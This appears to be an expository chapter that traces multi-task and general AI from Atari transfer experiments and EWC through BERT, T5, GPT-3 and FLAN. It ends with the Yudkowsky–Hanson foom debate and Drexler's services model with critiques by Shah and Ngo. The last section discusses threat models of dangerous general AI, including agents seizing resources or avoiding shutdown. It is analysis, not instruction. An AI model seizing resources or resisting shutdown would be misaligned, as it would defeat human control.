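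Parisotto and colleagues tested transfer directly. They distilled 13 games into a larger network, replaced its output layer, and used the other weights as the starting point for DQN on seven new games. After 3 million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network scored 216 and one with random starting weights scored 29. By 10 million frames the gap had narrowed, with scores of 311 and 259. Pong was among the 13 games, and a network that can already find a ball and a paddle has less to learn in Breakout. In Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any of the 13, the pretrained network did worse, scoring 23 after 10 million frames against 34 for the network with random starting weights.

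Distillation shows that one modest network can hold the skills of several specialist networks. It is less useful for acquiring those skills, because researchers must first train every specialist.

### Protecting the weights that old tasks need

Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked on the harder case, in which tasks arrive one after another and the old data is gone. Many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so there is probably a good solution for task B close to the one already found for task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), looks for it by adding a penalty to the loss for B:

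L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*_A,ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight and θ\*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on A would rise if that weight moved, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that A depends on. If λ is 1 and two weights both move 0.5 from their old values, one with F = 10 adds 1.25 to the loss and one with F = 0.1 adds only 0.0125. Training on B can therefore change the second weight with little penalty.

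"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" (2017) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to a network's weights according to how much they mattered for earlier tasks. The paper first tested EWC on handwritten digits, where each new task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier scramblings. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but kept the network from learning the second one properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and still remembered the first.

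"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" (2017) trained one network on ten Atari games in blocks, sometimes returning to an earlier game. It capped each game's score at 1, the human level, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never retained more than one game at a time. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned several games but did not match ten separate DQNs. It also relied on several aids, including a separate replay memory for each game, small game-specific adjustments in every layer, and a module that identified which game was on the screen.

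Part of the shortfall seems to come from F. When the researchers added noise only to combinations of weights that were irrelevant according to F, the score still dropped, so EWC was constraining some important weights too weakly. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it makes new tasks slightly slower to learn.

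### Eight tasks across speech, images and text

In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained one network at Google on tasks with different types of input, unlike Atari games, which all share a screen and a joystick. They trained it to recognise speech, classify and caption photographs, parse English sentences into grammatical trees, and translate English to and from German and French.

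Small sub-networks convert text, images and sound into a common internal format and convert the results back into words or categories. Tasks with the same type of data share a sub-network, so all four translation tasks use the same one. Most of the computation happens in a large shared body. A command such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" at the start of the output determines which task the network performs.

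It was well behind the best specialists of the time. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 86% of photographs, against 95% for the best specialist, and its English–French translations scored 30.5 against 40.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Kaiser and colleagues put this down to a lack of tuning. They also compared joint training with training the same kind of network on one task at a time:

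| Task | Accuracy, trained jointly | Accuracy, trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 66% | 67% |
| English to German | 72% | 71% |
| Speech | 41% | 23% |
| Parsing | 98% | 97% |

Performance on the large tasks fell little or not at all, and performance on tasks with less data improved. Even training on photographs alongside parsing raised the share of perfectly parsed sentences from 11.7% to 12.7%, and training on all eight tasks raised it to 14.5%. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that such different tasks share some basic computations.

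However, the jointly trained network had 240 "expert" sub-networks available in each of two layers, while the single-task networks had 60. Some of the gain in speech may come from this extra capacity, and finding out would require training single-task networks of the full size.

### PopArt: making every game count equally

Hessel and colleagues point out that tasks like these already have errors on similar scales, which may be why joint training became common for them sooner than in reinforcement learning. They aimed to train one set of weights on all 57 Atari games.

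They started from IMPALA, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) designed to train a single agent on many tasks. Many copies of the network play at once and send their experience to a central learner, which corrects for the copies acting on slightly outdated weights. The network outputs a policy and an estimate of the return. If an action leads to a higher return than estimated, training makes that action more likely, in proportion to the difference. A return 80 points above the estimate therefore has a hundred times the effect of a return 0.8 points above it, even if both are equally unusual for their games.

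PopArt puts the surprises on one scale. It does the following separately for each game:

1. It keeps a running average μ of the returns G and a running average ν of their squares. After each batch of play, μ becomes (1 − β)μ + βG and ν becomes (1 − β)ν + βG², with β = 0.0003. The spread of the returns is σ = √(ν − μ²).
2. The last layer of the network outputs a normalised estimate, n = w·f + b, where f stands for the features computed by the earlier layers. The estimate in points is v = σn + μ.
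3. Training uses the normalised surprise, (G − μ)/σ − n, to update both the estimate and the policy.
4. When the averages change to μ′ and σ′, PopArt also changes the last layer: w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

Without the last step, every change in μ or σ would shift all the estimates for that game, and the network would have to relearn what it already knew. Suppose μ = 100, σ = 20, w = 0.5, b = −0.5, and the current situation has a single feature, f = 2. Then n = 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and v = 20 × 0.5 + 100 = 110 points. The agent improves, and the averages rise to μ′ = 150 and σ′ = 40. (In practice they move much more gradually.) With the old last layer, the estimate would jump to 40 × 0.5 + 150 = 170, though nothing about the situation has changed. PopArt instead sets

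w′ = (20/40) × 0.5 = 0.25

b′ = (20 × (−0.5) + 100 − 150)/40 = −1.5

The normalised estimate is now 0.25 × 2 − 1.5 = −1, and v = 40 × (−1) + 150 = 110, as before.

If the actual return is 190, the raw surprise is 80 points and the normalised surprise is (190 − 150)/40 − (−1) = 2. In a game with scores a hundred times smaller, the raw surprise would be 0.8 and the normalised surprise would still be 2.

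The network has a separate return estimate for each game but only one policy, which receives no label identifying the game. The estimates are needed only in training, so the finished agent plays all 57 games from the screen alone. This makes it a purer example of a single network than the distilled student, which has ten output layers.

The median human-normalised scores over the 57 games were:

| Training rewards | Starting positions | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
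|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped to between −1 and +1 | Random | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Clipped to between −1 and +1 | From human play | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Original points | Random | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Original points | From human play | 1.0% | 93.7% |

When trained on the original points, plain IMPALA learned nothing in at least half the games, while PopArt's median score fell by only a few points. Hessel and colleagues also tested whether the gain could come from the extra weights that the separate return estimates add. A version of IMPALA with separate estimates but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from the normalisation.

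A median of 110.7% means that one set of weights beat the human reference in at least 29 of the 57 games, the first time any agent had done so. The median doesn't show how well the agent played the other 28. Hessel and colleagues add that the agent outperformed 57 separate DQNs while using the same total amount of play, about 11.4 billion frames. But DQN was an old method by then, and the frame count covers only one of the 24 copies that they trained in parallel to tune the settings. PopArt removed one obstacle to sharing weights, but they did not test the agent on any game outside its training, so the results don't show whether learning 57 games better prepares a network for a new one.

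### XLand: one agent on tasks it had never seen

To study new tasks properly, researchers need far more than 57 of them. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built a generator called XLand at DeepMind. An XLand task combines three things:

- A world, which is a walled area made of tiles, ramps and platforms, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A nine-by-nine world has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.
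- A game, which gives each player a goal. Goals consist of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, joined by "and", "or" and "not". About 200 conditions yield more than 10³⁷ two-player games. In hide and seek, for instance, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is not to be seen.
- The other players, up to two of them, who may help, compete or do nothing.

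The agent receives a first-person view of the world and its own goal, but not the other players' goals. Each round lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for every step on which its goal is met.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before using a task, the training program ran the agent and a randomly acting player on it ten times each. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. As the agent improved, the tasks that passed became harder. Training without this filter cut the agent's score on its weaker games by about 65%. The team trained five generations of agents this way, starting each new generation by distilling from the best agent of the previous one, and used PopArt to normalise the return estimates.

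They then tested the last agent, with its weights fixed, on 11,746 generated tasks kept out of training. It scored at least one point in 95% of them. The team examined the rest and judged them impossible even for people, mostly because they required making another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. One point out of 900 is a low threshold, but the agent also did well on a stricter measure, which compared its scores with those of the best mixture of the team's trained agents. Its median score was 112% of that reference, and its score at the 10th percentile was 82%.

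The test tasks were new combinations of familiar parts, with the same controls, physics and types of condition. The 42 hand-designed tasks differed more from the training tasks. The agent played hide and seek and capture the flag reasonably well without having trained on either. One world had no ramp to a higher platform, a situation the training generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform's edge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. This is a single selected episode, and the agent may have succeeded more by luck than by planning.

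The agent failed when it had to build several ramps in a row. When the target lay across a chasm, it fell in and stayed there, because no training world had contained a place without a way out. In another task, the agent only had to lead a second player, which followed it around, to a certain floor. It never did, apparently because it didn't experiment to find out how the other player would react.

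It learned an easy version of this last task after half an hour of further training, or 100 million steps. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, the unchanged agent got 39% of the maximum 900 points, and separately fine-tuned copies got 77%. New networks trained for the same 100 million steps got 9% and never scored on most tasks. This is strong evidence that the earlier training transfers, though the comparison doesn't count the training that went into the five generations.

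Some readers who discussed XLand online were struck that the same agent did all these tasks, and one asked whether DeepMind had solved catastrophic forgetting. XLand wasn't much of a test of that, because training kept drawing on a wide mix of tasks. The same reader wondered whether the technique could produce one agent that played both chess and Go. Someone replied that MuZero had already done this, but someone else asked whether MuZero used a separate agent for each game. A reader who had always thought MuZero was a single system checked the published paper and agreed that the agents were separate. Another said that a single network would have to work from pictures of the board to play both games, as the XLand agent worked from pictures of its world.

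## 2018 to 2022: language processing moves from one copy per task to one model

A single network can do many tasks only if the tasks share a format for inputs and outputs. For Atari, that format was a screen and a joystick. For nearly every language task, it can be plain text, but researchers at first trained a separate copy of a network for each task. They moved to a single model between 2018 and 2022. Later general models have far surpassed the scores from those years.

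### BERT and GLUE

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network at Google in two stages. They first pretrained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. They hid some of the words, and the network learned to predict them from the words on both sides. It also learned to judge whether one passage had followed another in the original text. Nobody had to label the text, because it already contained the answers.

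The second stage was fine-tuning on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT converts the pair of sentences into a list of numbers, C, which has 1,024 entries in the larger version. Devlin and colleagues added a classifier layer, W, with a row of 1,024 weights for each possible label, and computed

label probabilities = softmax(C · Wᵀ)

Each row produces a score for its label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, the new layer has 2,048 weights, while the rest of the network has 340 million. But fine-tuning changed all of the weights, so every task had its own copy of the network. BERT set new records on 11 tasks this way, but no single copy could do all 11. A copy fine-tuned to judge film reviews, for example, could only output "positive" or "negative". The tasks shared a training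 method and a starting checkpoint, so fine-tuning each new copy took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

BERT's best-known result was a score of 80.5 on GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *GLUE*. Researchers run their system on the test questions and upload the answers to a website, which scores each task and averages the scores. They upload only the answers, so the average doesn't show whether one network or nine produced them. BERT's 80.5 is the average score of copies that were fine-tuned separately.

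Wang and colleagues designed GLUE to encourage sharing knowledge across tasks, so they included some tasks with very little training data (one has 634 examples). They expected that separate networks without pretraining would eventually fall behind. Their best jointly trained baseline scored 70.0, against 66.5 for the best set of separately trained networks, though even the joint network had a separate classifier for each task. BERT then beat both with a separate copy for each task. These copies shared knowledge through their starting weights, and GLUE's rules treated this the same as sharing the finished weights.

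### Every task as text

McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) set a stricter test in *The Natural Language Decathlon*. Their test, decaNLP, required one network to do ten tasks, including translation, summarisation, judging film reviews and writing database queries. They rewrote every example as a question about a text, with an answer in words. The question might ask for a German translation, or whether a review is positive or negative. Because the question specifies the task, the network needs no separate layer for each one.

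The decaNLP score is the sum of ten scores out of 100. McCann and colleagues gave no total for ten separately trained networks, because they considered it "not well-defined" without some mechanism for choosing between the networks. GLUE, by contrast, had given separately trained networks an overall score. The separate decaNLP scores add up to 586, against 572 for the best single network. The single network did better on three tasks and worse on seven. It scored 34.7 rather than 15.6 on extracting facts from text, but 13.7 rather than 25.5 on translation. Given the lower translation score, the paper's claim of "little evidence of catastrophic interference" is generous.

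The network could copy words from the question into its answer, which let it handle some new labels. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry", it sorted reviews almost as well as before, although it had never trained on the new labels. BERT's classifier layer can't do this, because its rows have no connection to the labels' wording.

OpenAI applied GPT-2 (2019) to tasks without training it on them specifically. GPT-2 was a language model, a network that learns to predict the next word, with 1.5 billion weights. To get a summary, its developers put "TL;DR:" (too long, didn't read) after an article and let the network continue the text (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). The results were mostly poor. GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test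 of factual questions, and by 2020 it was more than 35 points behind the best system on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage.

Raffel and colleagues built T5 at Google and put a short instruction in front of every input. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the network had to output "Das ist gut." They also turned numbers into text. In the task of rating how similar two sentences are, a rating of 2.57 became the string "2.6". All the tasks could therefore use the same network design, loss and training procedure.

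The text format made it possible to use one set of weights, but separate copies still did better:

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE (a later set of language tasks) | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then a copy for each benchmark | 83.3 | 71.4 | 39.8 |
| One run on all tasks together | 81.4 | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| One run on all tasks, then a copy for each benchmark | 83.1 | 71.0 | 39.8 |

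Even the middle row flatters the joint network, because the researchers could pick a different checkpoint from the run for each task.

Part of the difficulty was deciding how much of each task to include. If one task has 40 million examples and another has 100,000, sampling in proportion to size gives the small task only 0.25% of the training. Equal shares cause the network to memorise the small task and neglect the large one. Raffel and colleagues tried counting each dataset as no larger than a cap, K:

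share of task m = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eₙ, K)

Here eₘ is the number of examples of task m, and the sum covers all the tasks. A cap of 500,000 would raise the small task's share to 17%. But no single cap was best for every task. English-to-French translation did best with the highest cap tested, and SuperGLUE with the lowest.

### GPT-3: the task goes in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages. The researchers then tested it without changing its weights. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction and the problem. A one-shot test adds one solved example, and a few-shot test usually adds between 10 and 100, as many as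 fit within the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. The researchers called picking up a task from the prompt "in-context learning".

For the task of deciding whether a claim follows from a text, a zero-shot prompt in their format looks like this:

```
The museum closed in 2009 and reopened in 2012. question: Visitors could enter the museum in 2010. True or False? answer:
```

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples first:

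```
The shop shuts every May. question: The shop is open all year. True or False? answer: False
Ana plays the cello and the harp. question: Ana plays an instrument. True or False? answer: True
The museum closed in 2009 and reopened in 2012. question: Visitors could enter the museum in 2010. True or False? answer:
```

The evaluator compares the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to "True" and "False" as the next word and takes the more probable word as GPT-3's answer. This comparison replaces BERT's classifier layer. BERT has to learn the two rows of W from labelled examples, about 2,500 for this task in GLUE, whereas GPT-3 already learned to assign probabilities to both words during pretraining.

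Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned specialists:

| Benchmark | GPT-3, few-shot | Fine-tuned BERT | Best fine-tuned system listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 71.2 | – | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE, average of eight tasks | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| COPA (choosing a plausible cause or effect) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense in two sentences) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

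The TriviaQA result is the most impressive, because the system that scored 68.0 could search 21 million documents and GPT-3 could not look anything up. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 with 32 solved examples per prompt narrowly beat BERT, which had been fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples in all. But GPT-3 scored 17 points below the best specialist model.

On WiC, GPT-3 scored no better than the 50% expected by chance, even after the researchers tried several phrasings. They noticed that it was often weak at comparing two pieces of text. This may be because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides.

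People still did some of the adapting. Brown and colleagues wrote a prompt format for each task, and where they had separate development data, they tried different numbers of examples and kept the number that worked best. This is much less work than fine-tuning, but it resembles tuning settings by hand for a game.

### FLAN and T0: holding out whole kinds of task

GPT-3 often did much worse with only an instruction than with examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried to fix this by training a model to follow instructions in general. Their model, FLAN, started as a Google language model with 137 billion weights. The experiment went as follows:

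1. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or reading comprehension.
2. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. A few turned the task around, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one.
3. They left out one whole cluster and fine-tuned the model on the others. They also left out close relatives, so before testing on inference between sentences they removed the paraphrasing tasks too.
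4. They tested the model on the missing cluster with instructions alone.

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it also beat GPT-3 with examples in the prompt. These counts use the template that scored best on development data for each dataset. Scores on held-out task clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues trained the model on more clusters. When they fine-tuned on the same tasks without instructions, the model did substantially worse, so training on many tasks doesn't explain the whole gain.

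FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to completing a sentence, presumably because an instruction adds little there. On tasks left out of training, fine-tuning improved the scores of models with 68 and 137 billion weights but lowered those of models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

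FLAN's results also come from more than one set of weights, because the team fine-tuned a new model for each held-out cluster, leaving that cluster out of the training data. The 20 wins are strong evidence that the recipe produces models that can do new kinds of task, but no single checkpoint achieved all 20.

The BigScience research project ran a similar experiment with held-out groups of tasks, producing a model called T0. Its developers rewrote many labelled datasets as prompts, with several wordings for each, and fine-tuned a pretrained network on the mixture. Given no examples, T0 often beat models up to 16 times its size on standard datasets, according to the survey *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023). On part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of unusual tasks, it beat models up to six times its size. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*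 (2021), the T0 paper, reports that including many different prompts was important.

### A list of tasks that nobody wrote

Before a BERT model or a DQN agent could do a task, its developers had to choose the task, obtain data or a simulator for it, and run the training. A user of GPT-3 could describe a task that OpenAI had never considered and see within seconds how well the model did, so the tasks were no longer limited to a list the developers had chosen. XLand's agent could also take on new goals, but only ones built from conditions its developers had supplied.

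A new task could be as informal as using a made-up word. In one test, Brown and colleagues defined an invented verb, "to screeg", as swinging a sword at something, and asked GPT-3 for a sentence that used it. GPT-3 wrote one in which two people "screeghed" at each other and then went for ice cream.

This kind of generality is harder to measure. An evaluator can test all 57 games that an Atari agent trained on, but can only sample from the tasks that people might type. The model also can't do some of those tasks. GPT-3 almost never restored a word spelled backwards, even when given 100 examples. Still, users could now test what a model could do without training it first, and some later arguments about AI risk cite GPT-3 for that reason.

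### Which tasks were really new?

GPT-3's scores could be inflated, because it trained on so much of the web that its training text may have included the test questions and their answers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they flagged test examples that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 on the rest. The check flagged more than half the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed.

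Many of the overlaps were harmless. For three reading tests, the overlaps the researchers inspected contained the passages but not the questions and answers. But the training data also included 132 of the 273 puzzles in the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the puzzles not flagged as overlapping. The researchers also dropped five tests of word prediction because the training data contained nearly all of their text.

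This is a fairly good answer to the worry about copied test questions, though the check would miss reworded ones. It doesn't show whether the tasks themselves were new. The web contains many translations and quizzes, so GPT-3 may be recognising a task it practised in training rather than learning it from the prompt. Brown and colleagues concede that they don't know how much it does of each, and that the answer probably varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, for example.

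Their best evidence for learning from the prompt comes from artificial word puzzles, which they thought unlikely to appear online:

| Puzzle | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word with rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restore a reversed word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The large gains in the first two rows suggest that GPT-3 learned something from the examples. But all the puzzles had the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word, and it didn't mention rotation or inserted symbols. So the examples may have helped partly by indicating which of GPT-3's existing skills to use.

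FLAN's held-out clusters are a better controlled test of a narrower claim, that fine-tuning on some kinds of task improves performance on others. The held-out tasks were excluded from fine-tuning, but any of them could have appeared in the web text used for pretraining. The original model had been trained on the same web text and usually did worse, so the improvement must have come from fine-tuning on other kinds of task. This is transfer even if the held-out tasks weren't entirely new.

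The objection weakens claims about learning more than claims about single-model generality. Even if GPT-3 had practised all these tasks during pretraining, one set of weights would still perform them all. Brown and colleagues add that it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch.

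## 2017 to 2025: the argument over which kind of generality is dangerous

GPT-3 was a single network that could do many tasks. People who worried about dangerous AI had already argued for years about whether danger requires a system like that or whether a general training method is enough. In 2017 they argued about this question in the case of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor.

### AlphaGo Zero: a warning or one more tool

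Since 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether an AI could "go foom", or suddenly become far smarter than anything else around. Yudkowsky thought one system was likely to do this over weeks or hours. Hanson expected the whole economy to improve together, as many companies developed and traded specialised parts and knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the predictions each made.

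AlphaGo Zero used no hand-designed features or human games, yet it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, AI couldn't improve quickly in many fields at once because each field needs its own stock of knowledge and specialised components. But AlphaGo Zero got stronger by learning from scratch instead of using the knowledge that Go players had built up over centuries, and a single laboratory built it without a market of outside suppliers. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without recursive self-improvement.

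Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" but still counted it as evidence. If progress is going to be slow and specific to each field even for an AI with humans' general ability, he argued, a program without that ability shouldn't have progressed this fast. He expected the objection that Go is a closed game, in which a program can practise against itself, and answered that people took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He concluded that anyone who assumes the rest of the world is too hard to learn quickly should write that assumption down and look for evidence against it.

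This argument is stronger about speed than about breadth. The training method did turn out to be general, as AlphaZero soon showed in chess and shogi. But Yudkowsky feared that one system would gain abilities in many fields at once. Such a system would need single-model generality, or at least the ability to apply the training method to new fields by itself, and AlphaGo Zero had neither.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more general tool. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are simple too, yet computers use them to sort lists far better than people do and to make superhuman predictions in many fields. Such tools had not produced human-level AI, because most software that solves real problems combines simple tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend most of their effort managing that complexity. Hanson had claimed that simple tools wouldn't be enough for a range of tasks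 as broad as the world economy, not that people had already found them all. He had estimated from past progress that AI of that breadth might take centuries.

One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero's simpler design had replaced some of the complicated combinations in earlier game programs, rather than just adding to them. Another pointed out that "the AI system" could mean either the trained network, which plays one game, or the whole training apparatus, which can learn many games but only one at a time. The same reader wondered whether a more general AI might one day do the researchers' tinkering itself and train narrow networks as it needed them.

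A third reader proposed a test that would favour Yudkowsky if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complicated. This soon happened with GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was much larger and could do far more. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it could also be said of these two models.

But GPT-3 fits poorly with the other half of Yudkowsky's argument. AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge and could play only one game, whereas GPT-3 could do many tasks because it had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes this point about GPT-4, and adds that DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II had to start by learning from human games.

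The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's, but the systems that arrived needed vast amounts of computing. He had also expected improvements to stay inside the AI project that made them, but most developers now use the same network design, the transformer, and borrow each other's improvements. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 generalised even more widely than he had argued it should. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise widely and didn't find one. The closest was a claim that an AI about as good as people at biology research would also have to be able to learn many other jobs.

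That claim is about single-model generality, and it has held up well, since the models that now help with research are mostly general. The sudden local leap hasn't happened; as of late 2026, several companies have models of similar strength. Hanson's estimate of centuries looks less accurate than either of these predictions.

### Drexler: general abilities without a general agent

K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that both the hopes and the fears rested on a wrong picture of general intelligence. People usually imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that a collection of limited programs could have the same abilities.

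He began by separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing difficult work well. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, the expert could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. A reinforcement learning program needs rewards during training, but the finished network plays without them. Each version a company releases can be fixed software that learns nothing further.

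A perfectly general learning method therefore doesn't have to produce a system that can do everything. It makes any skill possible to learn, but time, information and computing power limit which skills a network acquires. Even a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task. Drexler's example is a superhuman translation program, which might draw on psychology, history and geophysics but would still have the task of turning one text into another.

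He called such programs services. A service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. To cover new tasks, people would use services that build other services. Suppose a hospital wants software to plan its nurses' shifts:

1. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear.
2. Another suggests ways to build the planner.
3. Others train it, test it and look for security problems.
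4. After release, further services watch how it performs, collect feedback and prepare an upgrade.

The finished planner can't build software, and the services that built it don't have to plan shifts. In the notation used earlier, each product is a specialist R(Dₖ), and the generality lies in R and the services that choose the data and apply R. The collection of services can take on any task even if no single service can. Drexler said in a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the C in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as the G in AGI.

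Drexler thought this arrangement would be easier to control. Developers can test a fixed product before they release it, and people can check what passes between services. A program that only has to finish a small job gains nothing by seizing resources or avoiding shutdown. But he warned that services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained that Drexler's view is compatible with AlphaGo Zero and neural translation, where general methods beat methods designed for one field. The view allows for recipe generality, in the form of very general building blocks, and even depends on it. It predicts poor returns only from single-model generality, meaning systems that are general across tasks. On this view, an AI with a broad understanding of the world that is used only for surgery will be worse at it than an AI built for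 surgery.

Shah (2019), summarizing the report in a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that services would come first, because structured systems are available sooner and need less computing. But Shah expected a single general agent to do better than services at most tasks once someone could build it, because in computer vision and language processing, training one network on the whole problem had beaten joining separately designed parts.

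Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, added reasons for expecting this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He pointed out that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays would share that work. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, combining them in one system is more efficient, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining.

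Combining services is a problem in itself. Ngo thought that a service able to assemble others for any new task would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to carry out long plans, which would make it rather like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Overall, Ngo objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

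OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Looking back in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he now said that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought people would probably build general agents. But he still saw no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent is more valuable or safer, and pointed out that fine-tuning and prompts make it easy to give a general model a narrow role.

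Shah has been right so far. Companies compete to build general agents, and demand for them is strong. Drexler was right that AI would do more and more of AI research, but he expected a variety of specialised tools, and general models do much of the work instead. His distinction between a system's knowledge and its task remains useful, because a company can still use a very broad model only for translation.

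His distinction between learning and competence has held up less well. Models like GPT-3 can learn a task from the prompt, so they can take on new tasks even after their weights are fixed. Shah had raised a similar worry in 2019, noting that a trained network with access to memory might plan or learn while in use.

A general recipe can also be dangerous even if every existing network is narrow. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why nobody would assemble a general agent from the services, or use them to design one, as soon as that was possible. Shah answered that in Drexler's view the agent would add little, because the services could already do whatever it could do. Shah didn't agree with that view, and the demand for general agents since then suggests Dai's question was a good one.

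### Ngo: jobs with too little training data

In 2020 Ngo distinguished AI systems by how they became good at their tasks, rather than by how many tasks they can do. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task, while in the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned from other tasks to handle a new one with little or no training on it. He compared the first approach to electricity, a general technology that still needs a separately designed appliance for each use. His main examples of the second were GPT-2 and GPT-3.

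Task-based systems can use many networks or one. AlphaZero is task-based, and its general recipe trains a separate network for each game. The PopArt agent that played 57 Atari games with one set of weights is also task-based, because it practised every game it was tested on. Ngo's argument therefore requires transfer to held-out tasks, not just a single model that can do many tasks.

He expected the task-based approach to go a long way wherever developers can collect enough data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and he thought it might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He thought it would struggle, for example, with the job of a chief executive, who sets a company's direction, hires people and writes speeches. Doing any of this well depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, the government and how all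 of these will change over decades. Developers can't simulate so much of the world accurately, and they can't collect enough real examples because there are few chief executives and reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps for much simpler tasks.

Some of the most powerful jobs, such as making policy or leading a large company, are among the hardest to train an AI for directly. An AI that did them well would therefore probably have learned the necessary skills elsewhere. Ngo suggested that an agent trained to follow instructions in a simulated world might learn to plan and to learn quickly, and then adapt to real work. He compared this with humans, who evolved in conditions quite unlike an office and can still learn to manage one. This matters for safety because, if Ngo is right, an AI that can do these jobs will also be able to do a great deal that nobody trained or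 tested it for.

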